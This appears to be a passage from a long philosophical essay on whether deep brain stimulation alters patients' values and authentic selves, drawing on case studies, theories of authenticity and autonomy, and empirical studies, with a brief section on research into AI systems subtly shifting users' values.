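Pugh and colleagues objected to an earlier version of this view. They argued that authenticity is supposed to protect individuality, so it is odd to measure it by other people's values. Doctors could overrule a patient for her own good while claiming to respect her real wishes. The appeal to relationships only partly answers this objection. It gives the patient a good reason to want to stay in the healthier state of mind, but it does not show that this state is more her own. A young man who grew up in a strict religious community, for example, might alternate between faith and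 doubt. Outsiders would regard both as legitimate, so the test of tolerable values would not favor either. He would get along better with his family if he believed, but this seems to have little to do with which state of mind is really his.

### When a current makes the change

Pugh and colleagues allow that a change may be alienating when stimulation or a drug directly causes it. A depressed man who takes Prozac may feel more cheerful but still believe he is worthless, so his cheerfulness may make no sense to him. Talking therapy carries less of this risk because he decides to make the changes himself. But some people say Prozac helps them find their true selves, so directly caused changes are not always alienating.

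Consent can also make a direct change intelligible. Suppose a woman with anorexia agrees to DBS because she wants to lose her desire to be so thin, and it works. Pugh and colleagues say that she can understand the change in light of her earlier wish for it, even if she does not understand how the stimulation caused it.

This fits well with what Callard says about judging one's own values. The woman may have concluded long ago that her pursuit of thinness conflicts with her health, her friendships and her hopes for the future, yet still valued thinness as much as ever. Stimulation might bring her values into line with what she has concluded she ought to value. It would cause the change, but her own reasons would justify it. The case would be different if she had no such reasons and stimulation simply made her believe that thinness was worthless.

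Consent does not explain changes that the patient never sought, such as Mr. Garrison's new politics, and it is of limited help with the patient who has two sets of values. When she wants treatment, she can explain why she wants her values to change, but in her other state of mind she sees that choice as a stranger's decision to take away what matters most to her. Her doctors can treat her consent as the value that makes the change intelligible only if they have already decided which state of mind represents her.

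### How far back, and how good a reason

A doctor applying the coherence account would need to know which earlier values to consult. For the accountant, the values from before the illness are an obvious place to start, but Adrian has been ill since childhood. A value he held while ill might support his new openness, such as a long-standing wish to go to birthday parties with his wife. Pugh and colleagues' account allows this, since values held during an illness may still be a person's own. But they also allow that an illness may distort a person's values, and in Adrian's case it may be impossible to separate the distorted values from the rest.

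Patients may also produce reasons after the fact. A person who has changed will usually look for an explanation, and she can probably find one that fits among the many things she once cared about. Stimulation may also affect how well she judges herself, which would make her explanation even less reliable. A record of her values from before the operation would help check her explanation. One might instead ask what she would endorse if she were better informed and reasoned perfectly, but then the endorsement would come from a hypothetical person.

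The requirement of intelligible change may also be too strict for ordinary life. A man may care less about his career after his brother dies, or a woman may discover in middle age that she no longer minds what people think of her. Both may be unable to name an earlier value that gave them a reason to change, yet we usually still consider their new values their own. Pugh and colleagues need either to explain why such changes are authentic in ordinary life but not after DBS, or to accept that many people who have never had DBS live by values that are not their own.

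Janet's case depends on why she used to put her friendships first. If she had always thought that friends should be honest with each other but had been too frightened to act on it, her bluntness makes sense given a value she held throughout. If she had sincerely put her friends first, and nothing else she cared about gave her a reason to stop, her new priority fails the test, however firmly she claims it. Her remark that OCD had made her adapt to other people fits the first explanation, but her distress at having become less interested in them fits the second.

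## Change through a process the person directs

A person may have had some control over how her new values developed even if she cannot name an earlier value that explains them. On the process view, her new values are her own if she could direct the change as it happened, whatever those values are.

### Skills that stimulation can weaken or restore

Goddard judges brain stimulation by how it affects a patient's ability to run her own life. She draws on the philosopher Meyers, who describes autonomy as a set of skills for self-evaluation, self-determination and self-realization. People learn these skills from others and use them in social life. A person's authentic self develops as she uses them, rather than being something she finds already formed or creates by approving of her desires.

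The philosophers Mackenzie and Walker, whose account Goddard builds on, argue that autonomy also requires self-trust and self-respect. Suppose a woman can reason well about whether to leave her job, but always does what her brother advises because she assumes her own judgment is worthless. On their account, she must also value her judgment and her capacity to act on it to be autonomous.

Mackenzie and Walker therefore ask whether stimulation weakens these skills or restores them. Illness may cause a person to lose motivation, imagination or the ability to reflect critically, and treatment may restore them. But stimulation can also disrupt her skills so badly that she can no longer revise her life story.

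If Janet used to give way to people because she lacked confidence in her own judgment, treatment restored some of her self-trust, whether or not she had ever valued bluntness. But she also lost concentration and some of her interest in other people, and she needs both to work out how to live. So her case is mixed on this account, which seems right.

Adrian was freer to join in at parties but worse at noticing when he annoyed people. Others could have made up for this by telling him, but his wife now went out with him less. Mackenzie and Walker think a patient's ability to rebuild his life story depends partly on whether other people give him support and recognition. A clinician who agrees has a reason to help with the couple's difficulties as well as Adrian's compulsions.

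*Autonomy, Self-appraisal, and the Motive of Care* raises a problem for accounts that base autonomy on a procedure of rational reflection. An undemanding procedure is open to counterexamples, while a demanding one excludes people who seem autonomous. For example, a man who has looked after his disabled sister for thirty years may never have asked himself whether he values doing so, yet few people would deny that his life is his own. The paper concludes that autonomy consists in acting from one's substantive commitments. This objection applies less to Mackenzie and Walker's account, because the skills they describe include emotional and imaginative ones, but they still need to say how much skill is enough.

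Mr. Garrison, who took up charity and Democratic politics after his operation, is also a difficult case for the skills account. He may still be able to compare charities, listen to his daughter and trust his own judgment. That would show that he can run his life now, but not that he had any part in changing his values.

### Three people who come to love jazz

In 2023 Nora Ammann, who writes about AI and human values, proposed calling a value change legitimate if it came about in an acceptable way, whatever the new values are. She borrows the word from political philosophy, where it concerns procedures, so a fair election is legitimate even if it puts an incompetent leader in office. She prefers to judge the process because a person whose values have changed judges the result by the new values. Someone who has come to love jazz thinks the change was for the better, but his earlier self would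 have seen no point in it.

Ammann thinks that people's values are malleable and that most of us already accept some changes and object to others. She gives three examples:

- Daniel is so bored at a jazz concert that he falls asleep, but he suspects that he is missing something. He listens attentively for several weeks, goes to more concerts and gradually comes to love the music.
- Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological pressure and mind-altering substances to make its members love it.
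- Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommendation algorithm supplies video after video about it. A few weeks later Finley is obsessed.

All three end up with the same love of jazz, so the outcome cannot explain why Daniel's change seems fine and Elsa's does not. Ammann attributes the difference to Daniel's control over the process, which he determined himself and could have slowed, stopped or redirected. The cult exploited Elsa's psychology to take that ability away, even if she freely chose to go to the first meeting. Finley's case falls in between. Nobody coerced Finley, but the company designed its algorithm largely for profit, and such platforms can encourage compulsive use.

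Daniel's suspicion that he was missing something is what Callard calls a proleptic reason, a reason based on a value that a person only partly grasps so far. Such reasons offer a way around the dilemma about whether a new value follows from a person's old ones. Daniel's old tastes did not commit him to loving jazz, but he was acting on a reason of his own when he tried to hear what his friend heard in it.

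Mr. B.'s love of Johnny Cash resembles Finley's love of jazz more than Daniel's, because Mr. B. came to it by chance, with no earlier sense that he was missing anything. In one way he could reverse the change more easily than Daniel. He could turn off the stimulation, while Daniel cannot switch off what he has learned to hear. But Mr. B. would have had to give up the stimulation that relieved his OCD. A patient who becomes apathetic may also no longer care enough to turn the stimulation off.

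### Antidepressants, side effects and a bridge

Readers of Ammann's account tested it with harder cases. One began with the rule that a change is illegitimate if it comes from something acting directly on the brain, such as an iron rod or heroin. Antidepressants also act this way, but few people would object to them for that reason. Perhaps it matters that the patient takes them voluntarily. The reader then imagined a patient whose antidepressant unexpectedly gives her schizophrenia. The resulting change in her values hardly seems legitimate, even though she took the drug voluntarily.

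It seems reasonable to ask whether a person knew she was taking a risk and could respond once she saw the effects. Requiring people to foresee a change and agree to it would be too strict, since Daniel could not foresee what loving jazz would be like. Participant 17 did not choose her heightened sexual desire when she consented to the operation, but she noticed it and had it corrected, so she kept control of the process even though the effect surprised her.

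Another reader questioned whether a person must always be able to turn back. If stopping halfway across a hanging bridge would risk injury, a person could not safely change her mind on the way, but she might still approve of crossing it both beforehand and afterwards. The reader suggested that a similar change of values could be illegitimate but still acceptable, because acceptability also depends on what the person thinks of the change now and what she would think if she knew more.

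Ammann finds this argument appealing but doubts that a better-informed version of a person would have one clear opinion, or that anyone could find out what it was. She accepts that her criterion rules out some good changes. It would forbid pressing a button that made everyone peaceful, unless the process somehow respected each person's self-determination.

She may not need to give up the bridge, though. People who choose to have children know they cannot undo the choice and that it will probably change what they care about, yet hardly anyone thinks their new values are illegitimate. They directed the change by deciding to begin it. The ability to turn back matters most when people know little about where a change will lead, as is usually the case when they agree to an experimental brain treatment.

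### Changes that people do not notice

In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) propose that a value shift is authentic only if the person could in principle become aware of it. Otherwise she cannot correct it or judge whether it fits her "practical identity", the central commitments that shape how she sees the world, deliberates and acts. Buijsman and colleagues worry that doctors, managers and others who use AI to help them decide may pick up its biases without noticing, and that these small shifts may accumulate until they conflict with the users' core values.

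In one experiment, Vicente and Matute asked people to classify medical images. Those who had help from a biased AI system made more errors in line with its bias than people without help, and they kept making more errors after the researchers removed the system. In another experiment, by Jakesch and colleagues, people used a language model that favored one side to help them write posts about whether social media is good for society. They tended to adopt the model's position in their posts and to repeat it when the researchers later asked for their own opinion. Only 10 percent noticed the bias when it matched what they already thought, and 30 percent when it did not.

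These experiments show that people can absorb a bias without noticing, but they are weaker evidence about values. Misclassifying an image is an error of judgment, and someone can change her mind about social media while caring about the same things as before. Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge that the tests covered only one task after the AI was removed, but they expect the effects to last because people often consult AI when they are uncertain and open to persuasion. Jakesch's participants could have learned about the bias if someone had explained it to them, so they seem to meet the condition that a person could in principle become aware of it.

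Newer studies measure values more directly and differ on how long the effects last. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report a lasting effect in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that using language models shifts people's priorities toward a personal focus, but only temporarily. A temporary shift is less likely to accumulate, unless a person uses the chatbot often enough to keep renewing it.

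Ron Aboodi responded to Buijsman and colleagues in a 2025 commentary, *Inauthentic Value Shifts Induced by AI Decision-Support? A WEIRD Concern*. As Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2026) summarize his criticisms in *Inauthentic Value Shifts*, he argues that inauthentic shifts may be a problem when manipulation causes them, but are not a problem in their own right, and that only WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) cultures worry about authenticity and autonomy. These are objections to what Buijsman and colleagues think matters, so better experiments would not answer them.

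An everyday example gives the first criticism some support. A nurse who moves to a new hospital may gradually come to care more about punctuality because her colleagues do. Nobody manipulated her, and it is hard to see what is wrong with the change, even if she never notices it. Aboodi's earlier work with Shlomo Cohen helps explain why manipulation would make a moral difference. They argue that manipulation can disrespect a person's autonomy by interfering with her "deliberative project", her continuing effort to guide her conduct by the ideals, plans and policies she has adopted.

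Buijsman and colleagues reply that alienation from one's identity is a problem in itself. Janet's case illustrates this. Nobody manipulated her, but after brain stimulation she lost much of her interest in other people, and this troubled her. If a change in values were objectionable only when it resulted from manipulation, she could object only to the inconvenience.

Buijsman and colleagues cite evidence from Atari and colleagues that language models align with the values of the United States. They conclude that people elsewhere are at particular risk of absorbing values that are not their own. This evidence is about the models' values, so it does not show that people elsewhere care about authenticity. But a woman who puts loyalty to her family above directing her own life could still object if a chatbot gradually weakened that loyalty, because she would be losing something good, whether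 or not she cared about being authentic.

Dylan White (2024), in *Automated Influence and Value Collapse*, argues against the common view that automated influence is harmful because people have little or no control over it. "Value collapse" is C. Thi Nguyen's term for what can happen when people adopt a simple measure of something they value. A student who loves learning may start watching her grades, focus mainly on what raises them, and gradually stop noticing the curiosity that grades don't measure. She could drop the habit at any time but becomes less and less likely to see a reason to. Ammann uses the same idea to argue that preventing people from developing their values can also wrong them.

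### Whether final values should change at all

A critic of Ammann's account thinks that no process should change a person's final values, the things she cares about for their own sake. On this view, only her instrumental values should change, because they are her means to something else. The critic therefore sees a seemingly legitimate change of values as a new application of old ones.

If schooling became free for the children Ruth is saving for, she could stop saving without caring about them any less. But suppose a friend proposed a long, voluntary course of reflection that would leave her no longer caring what happened to them. She would have a good reason to refuse, because the children would lose someone who looks after them. Hearing that she could stop at any point would not reassure her.

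The critic's view is hard to test because the critic admits that people are often confused about which of their values are final. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) collect evidence that preferences change with age, with circumstances and through the act of choosing. For example, people often come to like an option more after picking it, especially if their original preference was weak. The critic can reply that such changes affect only instrumental values, or that people never had the clear final values they thought they had.

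John Stuart Mill's defense of liberty suggests a better objection. People have often been wrong about what is valuable, so they have reason to keep the ability to change their minds. A woman with anorexia who treated thinness as a final value would have to refuse any treatment that might change that value. The critic could reply that she has a deeper, fixed value, such as a wish to live by good reasons, which should govern how her other values change. But the critic would then also be judging changes by their process. The two views would still differ about Ruth if she cares about the children for their own sake. There the critic is more convincing, because a fair process alone gives her no reason to want to stop caring.

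### A fair process with a terrible result

One of Ammann's readers brought up a pill that makes Gandhi slightly more like a mass murderer. If each pill moved him 1 percent of the way and he were paid a million dollars to take it, the first would seem almost harmless. But each pill also weakens the scruples that might stop him from taking the next, so he could end up taking a great many, choosing each one and knowing what it would do.

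Ammann could answer that Gandhi, much like the student with her grades, was losing the ability to correct his course. Gandhi's reason for changing also differs from Daniel's. Daniel thought there might be something good about jazz, whereas Gandhi saw nothing good in murder and was paid to move toward it. The reader wondered whether Gandhi could sign an agreement restricting what his later self may do, but his later self might reject it.

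The process is harder to fault if nobody pays or drugs the person. Suppose a young man suspects there is something admirable in a movement that despises foreigners. He reads its books for months, argues with its opponents, remains free to leave and ends up full of contempt. Kanwal and Tran would also require his values to have a sound basis in knowledge, so his change would fail their test if the movement had persuaded him with lies. But a person can become cruel without believing anything false about the people he mistreats.

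Ammann's account would then classify his contempt as legitimate. That classification concerns how the change came about, which she separates from whether it is morally good. People blame this young man because he made himself what he is. If the cult had taught Elsa to hate foreigners instead of to love jazz, people would blame the cult first.

### A cure without consent

Suppose a woman with anorexia is close to death, and her doctors get a court's permission to stimulate her brain against her will. She then stops valuing thinness, sees her friends again and says she is grateful. By Ammann's criterion, the change is illegitimate because she did not choose it and could not stop it. Goddard's account is more favorable. If the illness had narrowed what she could imagine and care about, the treatment may have restored the skills she needs to direct her own life.

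The two verdicts concern different times. She did not control how her new values began, but she may gain some control over whether she keeps them. Over the following months she could spend time with her old friends, have the current temporarily turned down under supervision, and compare what matters to her at each setting. If she still wants her new values after that, she has done much of what Daniel did with jazz, but later. Her gratitude on the first morning is much weaker evidence that the values are hers than this would be. If her doctors refuse to let her adjust the stimulation at all, the change remains something they are doing to her, even if she is healthier for it.

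## The view that identity is the wrong test

Doctors who stimulate the brain of a woman with anorexia against her will can defend the treatment without deciding whose values she now has. They can say that she was about to die, that she could not make the decision herself and that the treatment saved her. Some ethicists think doctors should reason this way about every patient. They think doctors don't need to know whether a changed patient is still herself, and that asking may lead them to treat her worse.

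### Counting everything as personality

Synofzik and Schlaepfer (2008), in *Stimulating personality*, refuse to divide the brain into personal and non-personal parts. In passages that de Haan and colleagues quote, they count sensory, motor and even vegetative states (those that keep the body running) as legitimate parts of a personality. On their view, a stimulator that stops a tremor changes the patient's personality, as does any other effective treatment of the brain. A doctor can ask how much the personality changes and at which level, but can't decide from the answer whether to go ahead, because a severely depressed patient may need to change a great deal.

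Synofzik and Schlaepfer argue that doctors should judge DBS as they would any other treatment, by whether it helps the patient, whether it harms her and whether it respects her autonomy. In 2008 they concluded by these criteria that the evidence did not yet justify widespread psychiatric use of DBS, and that the case for enhancing healthy people was weaker still. But they thought neither use was wrong in itself, so better trial results could change their conclusion, whereas such results would not answer someone who opposed both uses because they alter personality.

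De Haan and colleagues object that this notion of personality is so broad that it is practically empty. Synofzik and Schlaepfer could agree, since they wanted to show that the notion is useless for ethics. But they have shown this only for their own very broad version. A hand tremor is not a core attitude on Witt and colleagues' model, and on a narrative account, losing it need not disturb anyone's life story. A doctor using either account can therefore still distinguish losing a tremor from losing one's faith.

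Some people who want a theory of the self have made theirs nearly as broad. Dings and de Bruin apply the philosopher Shaun Gallagher's "pattern theory", which lists eight aspects of the self, including the embodied, emotional, social and narrative ones, and treats each self as a particular pattern of them. The review *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* describes calls for inclusive models of this kind. De Haan and colleagues object that the theory only lists the aspects, without explaining how they relate or which matter most. Pugh thinks the right breadth depends on the purpose. A broad model helps doctors warn patients about everything that might change, but they need a narrower one to pick out the changes that raise a special moral problem.

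### The charge of triviality

Baylis is similarly skeptical that DBS threatens identity, and she considers what the claim could mean. If it means that DBS damages a fixed self, she thinks it is false, because nobody has a fixed self. If it means that people with Parkinson's disease struggle to be who they want to be, she thinks DBS is wrongly blamed, because the real threat is other people's prejudice. In a weaker sense, the claim could mean only that DBS changed the course of the patient's life, so she can't tell her life story truthfully if she leaves it out. Baylis accepts this but points out that it is equally true of a wedding or an earthquake. A man who marries after a brief love affair can't go on presenting himself as a bachelor, but nobody concludes that the marriage threatened his identity.

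The comparison is a weaker objection than it seems. A widower may also wonder whether his new indifference to his old friends is really his own, and the question matters to him even though bereavement is common. If anything, Baylis has shown that the question comes up more often than ethicists thought. It also has a practical use in DBS that it lacks elsewhere, because stimulation, unlike bereavement, can be adjusted. A clinician has to choose a setting for the stimulator, and if the patient doesn't recognize herself at that setting, that may be a reason to choose another.

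Baylis makes her exception for compulsive gambling because she thinks it shows a loss of agency, "the ability to make informed and rational choices". In her view, the patient's actions then result from manipulation of his brain rather than from his intentions or beliefs. But a man who crosses town to a casino intends to gamble, so Baylis needs a reason to discount that intention. It isn't enough that the stimulation caused it, since the stimulation also caused Adrian's chats with strangers.

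She could say instead that the gambler no longer understands what he is risking, which would make this a question of competence. But a gambler may know exactly what he is losing and hate what he is doing. Pugh compares patients like this to Frankfurt's unwilling addict. The problem seems to be that the man rejects the desire he acts on. That judgment relies on the endorsement test, which is one of the criteria for whether a desire is his own.

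### The wrong patients

In *What we (Should) Talk about when we Talk about Deep Brain Stimulation*, Bluhm and colleagues argue that ethicists have framed the problem too narrowly by debating whether the threat is to identity, autonomy, agency or authenticity. According to Pugh, they also think ethicists wrongly treat dramatic cases, such as mania, as stronger versions of what typical patients go through, when these cases raise different kinds of concern.

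The Dutch man who chose the psychiatric ward could not make sound decisions while he was stimulated. His case can be compared with that of a man de Haan and colleagues call Peter, whose compulsions about germs and counting had filled his days and even his dreams. When stimulation finally worked, Peter insisted that he had not changed as a person, though his life had. But he was surprised to hear himself accept invitations after years of making excuses, and he said he needed to get used to himself. Another man in the study was renting a lot of films to find out which genre he liked.

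These men were not losing their judgment, so a theory built to explain mania would be of little use to them. They might benefit more from talking with someone about what to do with their time. Bluhm and colleagues expect broader questions to help clinicians support patients better before and after treatment.

Pugh does not dispute that the cases differ in kind, but he thinks Bluhm and colleagues have made the difference hard to state because they use a single term, "self-related characteristics", for everything from authenticity to agency. Explaining how Peter differs from the Dutch patient requires separate terms for losing the ability to decide and finding out what one enjoys. If Pugh is right, ethicists should keep the concepts of the identity debate and apply them more carefully.

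### Advance directives

Sabine Müller, Merlin Bittlinger and Henrik Walter make a more serious charge, that the identity debate endangers patients. They worry about advance directives, in which people say how doctors should treat them if they later become unable to decide. A Ulysses contract is a stricter directive, in which someone asks her doctors to hold her to her present choice even if she later objects, as Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast.

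Advance directives assume that the signer and the later patient are the same person. *Personal identity, possible worlds, and medical ethics* (2022) explains that someone with Alzheimer's disease has to decide on behalf of a future self who, on some theories, may no longer be identical to her. But philosophers often defend such theories with thought experiments, and they disagree about the results. Müller and colleagues argue that when a disputed theory conflicts with an established practice that benefits patients, "practice wins over theory". Directives benefit patients by letting them exercise their autonomy. Müller and colleagues add that the law is neutral between the theories. If a woman believes she is a human animal and will survive dementia, she can sign a directive and count on doctors to follow it. If she believes she will be gone by then, she can decline to sign.

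Pugh replies that this argument assumes what it needs to prove. Suppose a woman signs a directive refusing antibiotics if she becomes severely demented. Years later, the patient enjoys the garden, remembers nothing of her former life and catches pneumonia. If the signer and the patient are the same person, doctors who withhold the drug are respecting her wishes. But if survival requires psychological continuity and the disease has broken it, they are letting one person die on the instructions of another who no longer exists, and the directive can hardly benefit the patient. To call it beneficial, Müller and colleagues must assume that the signer and the patient are a single subject of welfare, which the psychological theories deny. The freedom not to sign doesn't help the argument either, because only the earlier woman had it.

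This is a good objection to the argument, but it leaves Müller and colleagues' conclusion about DBS mostly intact. Pugh thinks DBS is very unlikely to break psychological continuity, so his objection matters far more for dementia. A patient who signs a directive before DBS can expect to still be the same person when it takes effect.

The conclusion also applies to less of the debate than Müller and colleagues think. Nyholm grants that a few arguments about identity, such as one by the legal scholar Merkel, imply that doctors should set some directives aside. But most of the accounts that Müller and colleagues attack are about life stories or what people value, and probably nobody could use them to argue for or against a directive.

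Müller and colleagues would replace the debate with research on personality changes, full information about the risks, and directives. They consider what patients and families say about the self too vague and contradictory to support a theory. Nyholm answers that these remarks are the reason the debate exists, and that clinicians can't inform patients about a risk to their personality without some idea of what patients fear losing. Research on personality changes has the same difficulty. De Haan and colleagues criticize an earlier interview study that asked patients whether DBS had changed their personality. It allowed only "yes" or "no" and apparently asked for details only after a "yes". A man who felt he had become more himself could truthfully answer "no", and the researchers would not learn what had changed.

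### Liking a change and owning it

De Haan and colleagues read Synofzik and Schlaepfer as ultimately leaving it to patients to say whether a change is good or bad. But patients' views on whether a change is good may differ from their views on whether it is their own. Participant 10 had been too insecure to speak up before the operation, and afterwards she felt that she sometimes spoke up "a bit too much". She still said that the new behavior belonged to her, much as Janet saw her bluntness as her own even though she disliked it. Participant 10's case is not ideal evidence, however, because she also tended to judge whether a change was hers by how pleased she was with it.

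The interviews contain no equally clear example of the reverse, a change that someone enjoys but regards as alien. De Haan and colleagues argue that this could happen and could give a patient reason to reject a change she likes. The most likely candidates are OCD patients who feel extremely happy at certain stimulation settings. De Haan and colleagues suggest that these patients may eventually reject the state as "unrealistically good", but add that only further evidence can show whether this happens. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* discusses whether doctors or the patient should set the level of euphoria if a stimulator can adjust it.

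If the patient is competent, none of this needs to be much of a problem for Synofzik and Schlaepfer. A doctor can respect a Jehovah's Witness's refusal of blood without having a view about God. In the same way, a doctor can lower a stimulator's setting because the patient finds her new cheerfulness alien, without having a view about the self. Her sense of who she is counts as one of her reasons, and respect for autonomy already covers it. De Haan and colleagues come close to conceding this when they say that clinics may not need a thorough theory of identity, as long as therapists ask whether the changes fit the patient and whether she and her family disagree about them.

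A manic patient may say he has never felt better, but de Haan and colleagues point out that mania distorts such reports of benefit. Doctors can still assess harm and competence without relying on them. The Dutch patient had run up serious debts and could not judge his own situation, which was enough to show that something was wrong. So the dramatic cases that started the identity debate are among those where doctors least need the concept of identity.

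### A contented patient

A less dramatic change is harder to assess without asking about identity. Suppose Ruth, the bus driver who was saving for her brother's children, has DBS for severe OCD. Her compulsions fade, and she goes back to work and is content. She has also stopped caring about the children, who mattered to her more than anything when she spoke to her doctors before the operation. They lose little, because an inheritance has since paid for their schooling and they have other relatives who love them. Ruth understands what has happened and is not manic. Her clinician knows of another setting that would probably control the compulsions just as well and might bring back her concern, but Ruth hasn't asked for a change.

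A clinician who considers only benefit, harm and competence should keep the stimulator at its present setting, because it works, a new one carries some risk of relapse, and Ruth is competent and satisfied. If the clinician also cares whether Ruth's values are her own, they should recommend a trial of the other setting and explain why, though Ruth is free to refuse. She has lost the attitude that most of her others depended on, and nothing she cared about both before and after the change gave her a reason to lose it.

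Synofzik and Schlaepfer could reply that loving the children was good for Ruth whether or not she misses it, so the benefit to her is also a reason for the trial. But suppose Ruth had stopped caring about the children after a long and bitter quarrel with her brother. She would have lost the same good, yet few people would want a clinician to propose a new setting to restore her affection, even if it would work. The two cases differ in whether the change was her own.

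They could also say that a choice is autonomous only if it comes from the patient's own values. Pugh describes the standard account in medical ethics, on which a person chooses autonomously if she understands the choice, makes it intentionally and is free of controlling influences. Ruth seems to meet the first two conditions, but whether the current counts as a controlling influence is in dispute. On broader accounts, her choice must also express her authentic values. A clinician who adopts one of these accounts will recommend the trial on grounds of autonomy, but must first work out which of Ruth's values are authentic, and the identity criteria were meant to settle that question.

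Identity therefore gives the clinician a modest reason to offer Ruth another setting when the usual tests give none. It doesn't entitle anyone to change the setting against her will, and a serious risk that the compulsions would return could outweigh it.

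## Do values change, or only mood and behaviour?

Ruth is an invented patient, and it is unclear whether many real patients lose a value as she did. If stimulation changes how people feel and act but not what they care about, nearly every patient would pass the core-values test, so doctors would have little use for it. The narrative view would matter more, because a person may still have to make sense of a new temper or a failing marriage.

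Several teams have followed groups of patients to see what changes, though most of their results bear on values only indirectly.

### Patients before and after surgery

Schüpbach, Gargiulo and colleagues (2006), in *Neurosurgery in Parkinson disease*, studied the 29 patients whose remarks Kraemer later reinterpreted. The team interviewed them and measured movement, cognition, mood, quality of life and social adjustment. By 18 to 24 months after surgery, movement and quality of life had improved and cognition had held steady, but social adjustment had not improved. Seventeen of 24 couples had marital conflicts, and only 9 of the 16 patients who had worked before surgery returned to work.

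This is weak evidence that anyone's values changed. A man who no longer cares about his work and a man whose employer has replaced him would both count as not having returned to work. There was also no comparison group, so nobody knows how many of the couples would have been in conflict anyway.

*Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* (Pham, Solbakk and colleagues, 2015) used questionnaires to measure personality in 40 patients in Oslo before surgery and after three months of stimulation. Average scores fell on two of the seven scales of a standard inventory, persistence (the tendency to keep going despite frustration or fatigue) and self-transcendence (self-forgetfulness, identification with things beyond oneself and spiritual acceptance). Relatives also reported that the patients thought less before acting, but the patients' own ratings of this did not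 change significantly.

Self-transcendence comes closest to a value, since someone whose score drops may care less about anything beyond herself. But only 31 patients had filled in enough of the inventory both times, and only 17 relatives took part. Pham and colleagues also compared scores on 17 scales without correcting for the number of comparisons. If nothing had changed, we would still expect about one of the 17 to look significant by chance. The simplest correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by 17, which gives about 0.003, and their strongest result, with a p-value of 0.006, misses that threshold. The contrast between relatives and patients is also weaker than it looks, because the two sets of ratings did not differ significantly.

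Lewis, Maier and colleagues (2014), in *Subjectively perceived personality and mood changes associated with subthalamic stimulation*, interviewed 27 patients before surgery and a year later. Six patients thought their personality had changed, and 10 of 23 caregivers thought the patient's had. The standard scales did not capture these changes well, perhaps because the scales are too coarse, or because people use "personality" to cover things like a better mood or a strained marriage. Patients with a tendency to hypomania before the operation were more likely to report a change.

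*Subthalamic nucleus physiology is correlated with deep brain stimulation* shows a similar gap between patients and those around them. Before surgery, patients, caregivers and clinicians gave similar ratings on a scale covering apathy, disinhibition and problems with planning. Afterwards, the caregivers' and clinicians' ratings became significantly worse, but the patients' own did not. The share of patients who count as changed therefore depends heavily on whom researchers ask.

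### New conduct, old convictions

De Haan and colleagues interviewed 18 people with OCD, of whom 13 felt more themselves, four felt unchanged, and one, Participant 17, felt less herself. De Haan and colleagues conclude that most of the 18 acted and dealt with other people differently but kept the same convictions and outlook. Patients regained interest in things but generally did not take up different interests. Some said they held the same opinions as before and now dared to say them aloud.

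This would explain why Peter insisted that he had not changed yet still needed to get used to himself. De Haan and colleagues also cite the finding against Witt and colleagues' core-periphery model, which they consider unhelpful in the clinic because it focuses on attitudes that patients mostly keep. That criticism seems hasty, because a doctor may still want a test that most patients pass if the few who fail it have lost something important.

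The evidence that the patients' convictions stayed the same comes mainly from their own reports. The interviewer asked whether they felt, thought or acted differently and whether they had changed as a person, which is different from asking what they valued and how much. Someone whose values shifted gradually may believe she always held the new ones. Janet, a patient in the same study, seems to be an exception, because her friendships came to matter less to her.

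Behaviour and values are also hard to separate. Janet might be blunt because she has lost her fear, or because she now cares more about honesty than about keeping the peace. Even in the second case, she might only be weighing two old values differently, so a study that listed her convictions before and after would show no change.

Reports of new convictions are rare. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* mentions a woman treated for severe Tourette's syndrome, a disorder of involuntary movements and sounds. She preferred her more "normal" self after the operation, but her family worried about changes in her political and religious views. She is the nearest real counterpart to Schechtman's Mr. Garrison. However, people also change such views without surgery, and a woman whose tics have faded may go out more and meet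 people who think differently.

In de Haan and colleagues' study, the only patient who saw no change at all in himself was one whom the treatment had not helped. This points the other way from their main conclusion, and they wonder whether doctors can relieve OCD without affecting the person in some way. One patient cannot settle that, but it would not be surprising if they couldn't, given how much of a person's life the disorder takes up.

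### Feeling estranged

Gilbert's distinction between deteriorative and restorative estrangement comes from interviews with 17 Australians who had received DBS for Parkinson's disease. Eight described feeling estranged from themselves to some degree, if only intermittently, and the restorative kind was more common. The four who had not experienced the disease as an intrusion on their lives reported no estrangement. But restorative estrangement can be dangerous. One woman felt so strong after her operation that she tried to move a pool table and ruptured a disc in her back.

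Another woman set off on foot to reach her husband, a journey that would have taken days. She said "I wasn't me", explaining that she knew her stimulation had been turned up that day and that the problem was "fixable". Her sense of what she could do seems to have gone wrong, rather than her desire to be with her husband, which was neither new nor strange. So a person can feel thoroughly unlike herself even when her values haven't changed, and might feel no estrangement at all if they had all changed together.

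### Whether the debate outran the evidence

Interviews like these contributed to a large philosophical literature, which some of the interviewers came to think had grown out of proportion. Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen (2018), in *Deflating the “DBS causes personality changes” bubble*, argued that ethicists had stopped questioning the idea that DBS changes personality, identity, agency, authenticity, autonomy and the self. They searched more than 1,535 articles for evidence. Kubu, Ford and colleagues (2019), in *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes*, report that in that search 21 of 64 papers identified personality changes, and only eight of those provided significant evidence. Several philosophical papers misdescribed the empirical findings or cited none.

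The count shows that ethicists were too confident. We can't use it to estimate how often patients change, because it is a count of papers, not patients, and a study that measured only traits would not have detected a lost value.

Kubu and colleagues, some of whom treat DBS patients, largely agreed with Gilbert. They added that many supposed personality changes are either symptoms of the disease or side effects that doctors can correct by adjusting the stimulator. The woman who set off to find her husband is one of their examples. They worried that unfounded fears would put patients off a useful treatment and make trials harder to fund.

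An afternoon of recklessness is surely not a new personality. But whether doctors can reverse a change doesn't settle what has changed, because a stimulator might alter someone's values for as long as a setting lasts. Correcting the change also sometimes brings symptoms back, as it did for Adrian, whose compulsions returned at every other setting.

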